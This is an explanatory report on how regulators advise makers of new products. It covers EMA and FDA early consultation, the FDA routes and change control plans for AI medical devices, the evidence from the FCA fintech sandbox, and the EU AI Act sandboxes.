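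The difference between makers who asked for advice and those who did not is far bigger here than in the EMA study. One reason may be that the procedure was new, so makers had little precedent to copy. Another is its three-month time limit, which Löbker and colleagues found was often too short to fix gaps in the evidence once a review had begun. About 70 percent of those who asked for advice were start-ups or small and medium-sized companies, so the advised group was not just rich firms. Still, makers chose whether to ask, some applications were still under review, and all three authors worked for the institute that gave the advice and made the decisions.

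Apps failed because their evidence was too weak or because they had flaws in data protection and security. Makers that failed despite getting advice had either not asked about the problem or not followed the advice. One was told that it was measuring patients' progress over too short a period, but applied with the same measurements anyway. Data security often had not come up in the consultations. An AI company that asked only the questions a drug company asks could also miss data security.

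### When the adviser is also the judge

*EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018), an editorial in the drug bulletin Prescrire International, argues that a regulator should set standards for trials in detailed public guidelines instead of advising companies privately. It argues that confidential advice, for which the EMA sometimes charges a fee, threatens the agency's impartiality. It cites the EMA's record on conditional approvals, which allow a drug onto the market early in exchange for further studies. Of the applications that followed the agency's advice, 71 percent succeeded, compared with 40 percent of those that did not. Prescrire suggests this gap might be evidence that working closely with companies compromised the reviewers, as much as evidence that the advice works.

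In July 2017 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, opened an inquiry into the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) contacts with companies before they apply, and publicly asked the agency's director what procedures it had for managing the risk of bias. These contacts were already routine. The EMA had received 582 requests for advice in 2016, and more than half of the 81 medicines authorised that year had gone through the advice process.

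Hofer and colleagues' results count against the idea that friendly contact alone buys approval, because companies that asked for advice did barely better than those that didn't. Of the 29 companies that consulted the EMA but left a deficient trial design uncorrected, 17 were refused approval or withdrew their applications. A subtler bias could still benefit companies that followed the advice, because reviewers who have called a trial design sound may find it hard to admit later that they were wrong.

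That bias is difficult to remove because any rule that makes a regulator's advice more reliable also makes its mistakes somewhat harder to correct. Under FDA rules, for example, device reviewers must document their reasons and get a manager's agreement before they reverse earlier advice. This protects the eye-scan company from a sudden demand for five cameras in month 18, but it also means that a reviewer who gave bad advice in month 3 has to do extra work and admit the error to a superior to correct it.

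One safeguard is to have different staff advise on a study plan and assess the results. The assessors would then have no personal stake in defending the advice, but they would have to learn the product from scratch and might disagree with the advisers. Innolitics advises companies that feedback from staff who won't review the application is worth little, however fast it arrives. Löbker and colleagues point out, from the regulator's side, that an application is quicker to process when staff already know the product. Li and Newberger value meetings partly because a company and the agency can "begin building a relationship" there, but Prescrire worries about such relationships.

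A partial separation might keep most of the benefit. The original adviser could explain the product and the earlier advice to the assessors, while someone else made the decision. That would need specialists for both roles, but an agency that has just lost thousands of people may not have two experts on retinal software. Publishing the advice after the decision, with trade secrets removed, would need fewer staff. Outsiders could then check whether the regulator treated similar companies alike, and the next company with the same question could read the answer instead of waiting 70 days for it.

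## Clearing medical AI and agreeing its later changes

An American company can sometimes learn what evidence the FDA wants without asking, by reading the published summary of the agency's decision to clear a similar product. The maker of the first product of a new kind has no such precedent, so it has more to gain from consulting the agency early. American law provides different routes for these two companies.

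### Three routes to the American market

In a 510(k) notification, the maker names an older device, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use and be as safe and effective as the predicate, but its technology can differ if the difference raises no new kind of safety question. Premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness with its own evidence.

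De Novo classification is for a fairly safe device that has no predicate and would otherwise need premarket approval because it is new. In a De Novo request, the maker shows that the risk is low or moderate and that the device works. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category with its own product code and a rule that later devices must meet. Those devices can take the 510(k) route, using the first device as their predicate. The De Novo route has existed since 1997, but until 2012 a company first had to file a 510(k) notification and have it rejected.

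Almost every AI device has taken the 510(k) route. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted the entries on the FDA's public list up to June 2026:

| Route | What the maker must show | AI authorisations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Equivalence to a device already legally on the market | 1,553 | 96.2% |
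| De Novo classification | Safety and effectiveness of a new kind of device with low or moderate risk | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of a high-risk device | 21 | 1.3% |

These 1,614 entries represent about 1,195 devices, because a new version gets its own entry if the FDA authorises it separately. The list is also incomplete, since the agency compiles it mainly by searching public documents for AI terms. Authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with AI inside.

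One De Novo decision can open the way for dozens of other products. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams when a brain scan suggests a blocked large artery. By June 2026, 27 manufacturers had received 85 further clearances in the category this decision created. Of the 19 AI products authorized through De Novo before 2023, 16 were followed by at least one other product in the same category.

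A company that wants to sell the next stroke alert can read the category's rule and the summaries of earlier decisions, run a similar study and send the FDA a finished product. Early contact would do little to reduce its risk of failure, so it may not be worthwhile. The first company had to propose the users, the acceptable error rates and the comparison without knowing whether the FDA would accept them. De Novo devices carry less risk than the ones Stern studied, but their makers face the same lack of precedent as the pioneers in her data.

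Followers can also more easily present a finished product because the 510(k) route requires less evidence. A maker can get clearance without a prospective study, which follows new patients under a plan written in advance. Alshahrani cites earlier research that traced many AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 back through their chains of predicates to devices without AI.

### IDx-DR, the first of its kind

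IDx-DR is software from the Iowa company IDx that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, much like the product in the eye-scan example. In April 2018 it became the first AI system with FDA authorisation to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They designed it with the FDA's input on the measures of success, the statistical tests and the study design. They don't say when the talks with the FDA began, but the first patients enrolled in January 2017, so the talks had presumably started at least 15 months before the authorisation.

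The trial took place in ten primary care offices, where existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. This avoided the main flaw in the eye-scan company's first plan, which relied on trained photographers in a hospital. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's answers. The software received pictures from only one camera model, so the trial couldn't show how it would perform with others.

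IDx paid for the trial, which gave it an interest in the result. An outside firm therefore locked the software before the trial and held the results until the end. IDx had no access to either, so it could not adjust the system to suit the test patients.

The researchers could fully analyse results from 819 of the 900 people who enrolled. Of these, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of those cases. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, was 87.2 percent under the planned statistical model. Its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly passes, was 90.7 percent.

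The trial's targets were 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity, and both estimates exceeded them. To pass the formal statistical test, though, IDx only had to show that sensitivity was above 75 percent and specificity above 77.5 percent, after allowing for chance. The confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the trial ruled out a true sensitivity of 75 percent but not one of 84 percent, which is below the target. Forty patients had no completed grade from the reading centre. Even if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent and IDx would still have passed.

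An almost identical version had detected 97 percent of cases in a laboratory set of photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to pictures taken by clinic staff and partly to a stricter comparison, because the reading centre's images covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's. A company that gave the FDA only the laboratory figure would have overstated the software's detection rate in the clinic by about ten percentage points.

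Unusable images are another problem that laboratory tests can miss. In the trial, the software rejected the images of 33 patients, about 4 percent of those with a completed grade. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a later comparison with eye doctors' examinations, found that both sensitivity and specificity fell when the researchers counted patients without a usable image.

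IDx's success is consistent with the case for early engagement, since a trial of this kind would have been very expensive to repeat. But it doesn't show how the company would have done without the talks. IDx's algorithm had almost two decades of published research behind it, so the company may have been one of those strong firms that would have succeeded anyway.

Companies that followed IDx-DR have clearly benefited from its authorisation. The federal rule that the eye-scan company must meet comes from that authorisation, and *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* mentions a competing product, EyeArt, that the FDA has since cleared. The eye-scan company could name IDx-DR as its predicate and copy much of the trial. But the FDA authorised IDx-DR for use by health care providers, and might regard screening by pharmacy shop staff as a different use. The company should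 ask the FDA about this in month 3, because it could need to take the De Novo route and run a different study.

### Recalls and missing clinical tests

Recalls are a closer measure of a product's safety than approvals. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 percent), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of these events. Makers began 79 of the 182 (43.4 percent) within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

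Lee and colleagues then looked at whether each maker had reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. Devices without it had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (margin of error 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones. Both figures are adjusted for medical specialty and for whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

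The study does not compare companies by how early they met the regulator. Early contact might lead a company to validate its product, and validation might prevent a recall, but the data cover only the second step. A company could discuss its product with the FDA for years and still skip clinical validation, which the 510(k) route often allows, or it could run an excellent trial without consulting the agency first.

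Even the second step is uncertain, because some devices are more prone to recall for reasons unrelated to validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 12.1 percent for AI sold as part of a machine but 2.1 percent for software sold alone. A maker may recall a scanner over a fault unrelated to its AI. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, which might explain part of their result for public companies. According to Alshahrani, seven large manufacturers hold 72 percent of the AI authorisations for imaging systems.

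In Ren and colleagues' unadjusted data, as in the earlier result, makers had recalled a larger share of the devices without a clinical study (7.8 percent) than of those with one (2.6 percent). Adjusting for hardware and other features shrinks the gap. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year is 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one. The margins of error, 1.6 to 16.8 percent and 1.2 to 12.7 percent, overlap almost completely.

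The model may adjust for too much, because it also holds constant the problems that users and makers reported after the device went on sale. If poor validation causes such problems, and the problems cause recalls, the model leaves out part of the harm that poor validation does.

Ren and colleagues did not compare companies by when they contacted the FDA either. To do that, researchers would need to know the date and subject of each company's first Pre-Submission and compare companies with similar products. Even then, a selection effect could explain the result.

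Recalls also miss errors that nobody notices. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Researchers had tested only three for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. A device can therefore go unrecalled for years without good evidence that it helps patients.

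### From trusted companies to planned changes

If the eye-scan company wants to support a new camera or retrain its network after clearance, it would normally need to make another submission for any significant change, which it might not be able to afford. The FDA first tried to solve this problem by assessing the developer, and later by approving a plan for the changes.

The first attempt was the Software Pre-Certification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which began in 2017. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* describes it as a way to speed up reviews for developers that demonstrated "organizational excellence". A company that tests its software well and responds quickly to complaints will probably do the same with its next product. Pre-Cert tried to use this tendency of good firms to make good products, which also complicates studies of early engagement. But a good firm can still make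 a bad product, and a start-up has little record to assess.

The pilot ended in 2022, and the FDA did not make it permanent. The main obstacle was that American law requires the agency to decide on each device. A good assessment of the developer could shorten a review but couldn't replace it unless Congress changed the law.

Some of the thinking behind Pre-Cert survived. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* describes the FDA's later action plan for AI software as an evolution of the pilot, with the same focus on a product's whole life. The agency had proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, while Pre-Cert was still running. It issued final guidance on them in December 2024 and updated that guidance in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a maker can include a plan in an application through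 any of the three routes.

Such a plan lets a company engage the FDA early on later versions of its product. A company that files its first version in month 18, with no earlier contact, can still agree with the FDA on how it will test the version it hopes to release in month 30. It can also use a Pre-Submission to ask for comments on a draft plan.

### How a change control plan works

A plan has three parts. Suppose the eye-scan company seeks clearance for software that works with three camera models. It expects pharmacies to buy a fourth model next year and wants to retrain the software once it has pictures from that camera.

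The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the company may make. Here it would cover retraining the existing network and supporting one more camera with a similar resolution and field of view. It would not cover detecting glaucoma, another eye disease, because that would be a new intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for a system to keep learning by itself or for a maker to replace the model however it likes.

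The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the new version, and what result the new version must achieve. For example, the company might promise to have pharmacy staff use the new camera to photograph 1,000 people whose pictures were not used in training. Eye specialists might find disease in 400 of them. The company could then release the update only if the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity, roughly the range of true values that fit the test result, lay entirely above 82 percent. A similar rule would apply to specificity.

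The number of patients in the protocol matters as much as the threshold. If the new version detects 348 of the 400 cases, its measured sensitivity is 87 percent and the interval runs from about 83 to 90 percent, so the update passes. If the company had tested only 100 people with disease and detected 87, the measured sensitivity would be the same, but the interval would run from about 79 to 92 percent. The update would fail, and pharmacies would keep the old version.

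The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks. For example, retraining for the fourth camera might make the software miss more disease on the other three. The company could repeat the test on all four cameras and keep the old version ready in case it needs to reverse the update.

If the update passes, the company can release it without another submission. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the FDA recommends a public summary of the plan, covering the intended changes, the test methods, the required performance and how the company will inform users.

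This arrangement is closer to the commitment in Henry and Ottaviani's model than a Pre-Submission is, because the company knows that meeting the agreed standard will be enough. But the company itself judges whether an update has passed, so for later versions the plan replaces an FDA decision with a form of self-certification against an agreed test.

### A real update to lung software

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in 2024, together with a change control plan. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if that information is missing.

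In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version needed a sensitivity above 30 percent and a specificity above 80 percent. It also had to pass a non-inferiority test, which required ruling out a drop of ten percentage points or more from the first version on either measure.

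| Measure | First version | Second version | Difference (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version met all these conditions, though chance could explain the small improvements. The conditions were not very strict, because ten points is a large allowance when the first version detected only 41 percent of cases. In a large enough test, a version that detected 33 percent could have met the sensitivity requirements.

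Another weakness is that the second version was tested on the same 300 people whose results had supported the original authorisation. IMVARIA trained that version on other patients, and using one test group for both versions made the comparison more precise. But if a company keeps testing new versions on the same people, one becomes more likely to pass by luck. A plan could prevent this by requiring a new held-out test set for each update, though this would cost more. IMVARIA staff also took part in the study, so it is not independent evidence that the plan worked well.

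### Why few devices have a plan

Most makers of AI devices have not obtained a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 16.7 percent (28 of 168 devices).

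The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different numbers of devices. Alshahrani found 235 AI authorisations in 2024, and 28 plans among those would be 12 percent. The researchers may also have differed in what they accepted as evidence of a plan. But even by the higher figure, five out of six devices had no plan.

Inexperience does not seem to be the main reason. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that there were other barriers not yet identified. One may be that a company has to know, before it has sold the first version, what it will want to change. A start-up short of money may also prefer a quick clearance to a longer discussion about updates it might never make.

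For some companies, a plan would not cover the changes they want most. The software company Aidoc has 35 entries on the FDA's list under only six product names, mostly because it sought separate clearances for software that flags different medical findings. Each new finding is a new use, so Aidoc would probably have needed most of those clearances even with a plan.

The public record is also incomplete for the plans that do exist. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of changes, a test protocol, an impact assessment and a method of notifying users, and found all four for 72 percent of the plans. For the rest, a hospital or a competitor could not fully check from public documents what the maker and the FDA had agreed.

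Plans work best for software with one purpose and a measurable error rate. A generative model that writes a medical report in free text has no single sensitivity to put in a protocol, and its maker may rely on an underlying model that another company replaces. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

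## Financial technology sandboxes and what they did for firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms in the UK treat their customers, created the first regulatory sandbox so that financial technology (fintech) companies could test services on a small scale before meeting all the usual requirements. Outside a sandbox, a British company with a new payment or investment service usually needs FCA authorisation before trying it on real customers, because even a small trial counts as regulated business. A medical device maker, by contrast, can run a clinical trial before it has permission to sell. The financial company may therefore spend heavily on authorisation before finding out that nobody wants the service.

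The Treasury had asked the FCA to study the idea after a recommendation from the Government Office for Science. The FCA predicted in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) that companies would reach the market sooner and find investors more easily. Its evidence on speed was Stern's work on the delays that pioneers of new medical devices face. The sandbox opened to applicants in mid-2016 and at first admitted them in cohorts. Companies have been able to apply at any time since August 2021, according to McKee and Troullinou (2022) in *Innovation*.

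Other governments quickly copied the scheme. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, including some that governments had only announced. Nabil (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, traces these figures to a World Bank count from November 2020 and warns that a large number of sandboxes doesn't show that they work. Several American states have struggled to attract companies to theirs.

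### From application to exit

To enter the sandbox, a ten-person start-up whose software recommends investments to the public must meet the five conditions in the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*. Its service must fall within the FCA's remit and serve the UK market, be genuinely new, and benefit consumers. The company must also be ready to test with real customers and need the sandbox to do so. The FCA counts it against a company if it already has a dedicated FCA supervisor or a large compliance staff, or if its service fits easily within existing rules.

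Because companies must be ready to test, the sandbox comes later in development than the FDA's Pre-Submissions. Companies can still make large changes at that stage. About a third of those that tested in the first cohort significantly changed their business models before a wider launch, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017).

The start-up has to submit a test plan with its application. The FCA asks in its application guide what the start-up wants to find out, what it will compare the results with and how it will measure success. The start-up must propose a test with enough customers to give a meaningful result without exposing too many people to the risks. It also has to explain what customers could lose and how it would wind down the test if it had to end early.

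FCA staff take two to three weeks to decide whether a start-up's application should go forward, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. The start-up can't appeal if it is turned down at this stage. If the application goes forward, a panel of senior officials usually decides within another 8 to 12 weeks. A start-up that gets in has about four weeks to prepare the test with a case officer, its main contact at the agency.

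The start-up would then apply for restricted authorisation, the form of relief that the FCA used most in the first year. It would become a regulated firm, but only for the customers and volumes in its test plan, and would have to meet only the requirements that suit a test of that size. For companies that are already authorised, the FCA can instead waive an unduly burdensome rule, give guidance on how a rule applies to the test, or issue a letter promising not to take enforcement action over the test. These promises are firmer than the FDA's answers to a Pre-Submission, but they cover only the test, and the letter doesn't protect the company from claims by its customers.

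The FCA considered testing only on informed volunteers, as in clinical trials. It worried that less experienced customers wouldn't understand the limits on their rights, and that cautious people would stay away and distort the results. It chose instead to agree protections case by case. Customers can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service and claim from the national compensation scheme if these cover the product.

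In one early test of automated advice, software immediately sent customers a report with an instruction not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked it. One company promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend 95 percent of its value without interest. The FCA made that company hold extra capital in case it had to make the loans. Companies that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing.

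A test normally lasts about six months, and the company must report the results within three months of finishing. If it wants to continue, it applies to have the restrictions removed instead of seeking a new authorisation. Every company needs an exit plan that would let it end the test at any point. One company in the first year used its plan because too few customers signed up.

Getting into the FCA's sandbox has become harder. The FCA accepted 131 of 375 applications (35 percent) to the first five cohorts, but only 14 of 142 (10 percent) in the year to March 2026, according to its *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026). The most common reasons for refusal that year were that applicants did not need support or were not innovative enough, and each applied to nearly 60 percent of refusals, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*.

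### Two studies of the same scheme

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli and three co-authors, 2022) found that companies were more likely to raise money after entering the sandbox, and raised about 15 percent more on average. Finextra's *Sandboxes help fintech startups raise money* reported these results as a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* puts the increase in the chance of raising money at 50 percent.

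The FCA says these figures compare sandbox companies with their "peers". The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation* goes further and calls them evidence of "a structural advantage that the UK deliberately created". But a selection effect could explain a gap between companies. A change after companies entered the sandbox would be better evidence. Cornelli and co-authors focused mainly on such changes, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* by Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), which studied the same scheme and reached a different conclusion.

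Hellmann and colleagues began with the 111 companies that entered the sandbox in its first five cohorts. They dropped those that were more than seven years old or lacked data from before or after entry. They paired each remaining company with a randomly chosen start-up from the same industry and founding year that had never been in the sandbox. This left 46 pairs with company accounts and 38 pairs with fundraising records, covering up to three years before and after entry.

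Their equation separates two differences:

*outcome = a + b × (ever admitted) + c × (already entered) + adjustments*

"Ever admitted" equals 1 for a sandbox company in every period and 0 for its match, so *b* measures the difference between the two groups before entry. "Already entered" equals 1 only for a sandbox company after entry, so *c* measures any change after entry. The adjustments cover industry, date and, in some versions, the company's age and whether it is based in London. The table shows unadjusted averages.

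| Average | Matched companies | Sandbox companies before entry | Sandbox companies after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Share of quarters in which they raised capital | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Capital raised per quarter | £722,000 | £402,000 | £325,000 |

Over the whole period, sandbox companies raised capital in 17.4 percent of quarters, 4.6 percentage points more often than their matches. That gap is statistically significant and stays about the same after adjustments. But the sandbox companies were already raising capital more often before they entered. Afterwards the adjusted rate fell by 1.4 points, a change that could easily be chance. They also had more employees than their matches, but with no significant growth after entry in the main comparison. The amounts raised are hard to interpret because a few very large investments dominate the averages.

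Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox did more to select good companies than to improve them. But even the evidence for selection is modest. When their equation includes both differences, the fundraising gap before entry is 5.5 points and no longer statistically significant.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from the equations. Cornelli and co-authors let the change after entry vary with fixed characteristics of the company, while Hellmann and colleagues estimated one average change for all companies. Suppose entry raised the chance of funding by 10 percentage points for companies outside London and had no effect on those in London. Estimating the change separately for each group could reveal the 10-point effect. With equal numbers in each group, the average would be only 5 points, which a small study might miss.

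The study by Hellmann and colleagues could have missed an effect of that size. The margin of error around the 1.4-point fall runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. From a starting rate of 19.6 percent, a 6-point rise would be an improvement of nearly a third. A 50 percent improvement would be almost 10 points, which is outside the margin, but the estimates of the amount raised are too imprecise to rule out a 15 percent increase.

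Another of their tests used only sandbox companies and compared those that had entered with those that had not yet entered. The upper limit for the change in fundraising in this test was about 9 points. The companies' workforces were also nearly 50 percent larger after entry, a borderline statistically significant result. Hellmann and colleagues describe these results as similar to their main ones, but the growth in staff is at least a hint that the sandbox helped.

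The comparison group causes problems too. The matched companies came from a database of high-growth start-ups, which lists some companies because they have received investment. Sandbox companies were therefore being compared with unusually successful fundraisers. The FCA also expects applicants to have enough money for the test, so many may have raised it shortly before they entered. That would inflate their earlier fundraising rate and hide a later improvement. Rejected applicants would make a better comparison, especially those the panel narrowly turned down.

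Sandbox companies might do well for three main reasons, and each would produce a different pattern. If the FCA simply selects good companies, they should outperform their matches by about the same margin before and after entry. If investors treat admission as a sign of quality, fundraising should jump as soon as they hear of it, before the test produces results, and should jump most for companies they know little about. If the advice and the test help, the gains should build more slowly and appear in sales, staffing and survival as well as fundraising.

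The flat fundraising pattern in Hellmann and colleagues' data fits selection best. The increase that Cornelli and co-authors found could come from a signal to investors or from real help, and funding totals alone can't distinguish the two. Researchers would need to know when investors learned of each admission and whether companies that won a place but never tested also raised more. Nine of the 50 companies the FCA supported in the first two cohorts never tested, which is too few for a convincing comparison.

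### Benefits to other companies

Hellmann and colleagues also tested whether sandbox companies made things easier for their rivals, as Stern's pioneers had for later device makers. For example, an early crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves as suitable by completing short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method.

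The researchers measured such benefits by counting new high-growth start-ups in 23 industries each quarter from 2015 to 2020, leaving out sandbox companies. For each additional company that entered the sandbox, about 10 percent more start-ups appeared in its industry two quarters later, and about 6 percent more a quarter after that. In a similar analysis of 18 industries, the number of companies raising capital was about 4 percent higher a year later. There was no clear increase in the four quarters before entry, so the FCA doesn't seem to have just admitted companies from industries that were already booming.

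The result is less secure than it looks. Hellmann and colleagues made 18 estimates, nine for new start-ups and nine for fundraising, and only three were statistically significant even by a lenient standard, when chance alone would produce about two. The 10 percent figure is too strong to dismiss as chance, but it is hard to believe as a measure of imitation because the industry categories are so broad. More than half of the 46 sandbox companies in the matched sample were in computer programming, computer consultancy or other IT services. Many companies in those industries have nothing to do with finance, and one sandbox test is unlikely to have increased the number of new start-ups there by a tenth within six months.

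Other entrepreneurs may also have noticed the same opportunities at about the same time as the sandbox companies. The FCA looks for new ideas, so it may tend to admit companies from fields that are about to grow. Imitation probably explains some of the increase, but these data can't show how much.

### Speed, survival and harm to customers

The FCA reported that most companies with restricted authorisation in the first year went on to win full authorisation, and that companies found the process faster and cheaper with its help. But an earlier version of the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* allowed 6 to 12 months for restricted authorisation alone. With the application stages and a six-month test, a start-up could wait 14 to 22 months before it was ready to apply for the restrictions to be lifted. To show that the sandbox saves time, the FCA would have to compare this with how long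 similar companies take to get full authorisation directly.

Some companies won a place in the sandbox but couldn't use it. The FCA could relax some of its own rules, but it couldn't provide a bank account or a business partner. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often couldn't meet the initial requirements for insurers, so some would have had to sell another insurer's policies instead. Banks refused accounts to several companies, particularly those using shared digital ledgers or digital currencies.

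Three quarters of the companies in the first cohort completed their tests, and in 2017 about 90 percent of those were continuing towards a wider launch. Raconteur later reported that 80 percent of the cohort's companies were still operating and that its start-ups had raised £135 million. Selection could explain much of this too, because the FCA had chosen companies with a product, a plan and enough money.

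Neither funding study measures harm to customers. Fundraising is a poor substitute measure, because an investor may be pleased with a company that charges hidden fees or gives bad advice. The FCA said that all tests in the first year kept to its standard safeguards. It also said in *The impact and effectiveness of Innovate* that early evidence suggested its innovation work as a whole had led to better outcomes for consumers, but it acknowledged in *Deeds not words* that some effects were difficult to measure.

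Individual tests provide evidence of benefits. One company sent money from Britain to South Africa at rates 5 to 50 percent cheaper than the best alternative. In another test, customers of a large firm who used a savings app saved significantly more than comparable customers who didn't. But these results come from a few months of close supervision with limited numbers of customers. Serious harm would be more likely later, when a company serves many more people without those limits. A better evaluation would compare complaints, compensation claims and customer losses over several years with those at similar companies outside the sandbox.

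### Whether admission is an endorsement

Companies value the sandbox partly because it helps their reputations. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance, companies gave greater credibility in the market as one of their main reasons for applying, according to FF News. McKee and Troullinou quote the survey's finding that acceptance increased credibility "with both investors and customers alike". The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports a related criticism that the sandbox can make companies look legitimate without dealing properly with risks to the wider financial system.

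The FCA replies that it doesn't pick winners. It states in its application guide that it cannot endorse companies' products or introduce companies to investors, and it counts a request for endorsement against an applicant. Its argument is reasonable, since investors may become more willing to invest simply because a company can now operate lawfully, which is useful information whatever they think of the product.

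But admission also reflects a judgement of merit. The FCA accepts only products it considers new and likely to benefit consumers, and it publishes the names of companies once they start testing. In 2015 it listed encouragement to investors as an advantage of restricted authorisation, and it now promotes its services with the 50 percent and 15 percent funding figures. Because the FCA has become much more selective, investors may now see admission as a stronger sign of merit than they did during the years Hellmann and colleagues studied.

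Critics also worry that the sandbox favours insiders. Barclays, NatWest and the London Stock Exchange Group have all used it, though they already had plenty of experience with regulators. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reported that most companies in the Deloitte survey found authorisation daunting, and that start-ups new to financial regulation struggled more than others. Companies that can afford experienced lawyers may therefore benefit more than the ones the scheme was meant to help.

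The FCA's preference for companies without their own supervisors or large compliance teams works against this. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* reports that 87 percent of the companies that applied in 2025 to the sandbox or to Innovation Pathways, a related advice service, were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, and 90 percent were using the FCA's innovation services for the first time. These figures describe applicants, so small companies could still be less likely to get in. Some companies also return. Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial documents clearer, tested in the sandbox in 2022–23 and won another place in 2026.

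Hellmann and colleagues found more new companies in the markets that sandbox companies served. To the extent that this result is reliable, it counts against the criticism that the sandbox mainly protected insiders, which should have made rivals less willing to enter. It doesn't answer the concern about endorsement, because investors could overrate sandbox companies even while rivals learn from them. The FCA keeps companies' proposals confidential, so rivals must often guess from the products that reach the market what it allowed.

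## Sandboxes for AI systems

Sandboxes for AI copy the FCA's basic arrangement, a supervised trial followed by a report, but their regulators have more to work out. The FCA could easily check whether a payment had arrived, whereas a regulator of medical software first has to decide how to measure the software's errors, and sometimes whether its rules cover the software.

### What the EU's AI Act offers

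The AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or share one with other countries. Under Article 57, a company may use the sandbox to develop, train and test an innovative system for a limited time before it goes on sale, and some tests may take place in real-world conditions. Any company that makes an AI system, or plans to, may apply. Small and medium-sized companies can take part for free, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, the final report on a German sandbox trial.

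A company like the eye-scan start-up would first agree a sandbox plan with the authority. Officials would then explain what the rules require of the product, without acting as the company's lawyers. At the end, the authority would write an exit report on what the company had done and learned.

Under Article 57, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take this report positively into account to speed up the conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements. The notified body could still reject the eye-scan software. Makers of recruitment or credit software usually have no outside review to shorten, so for them the report would mainly be evidence that they took care if an authority investigated later.

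If a company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority can fine it for breaching the AI Act. The same applies to other laws, such as data protection law, but only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the system and gave guidance on it. The company remains liable for harm to other people, so a patient whose eye disease the software missed during a trial could sue.

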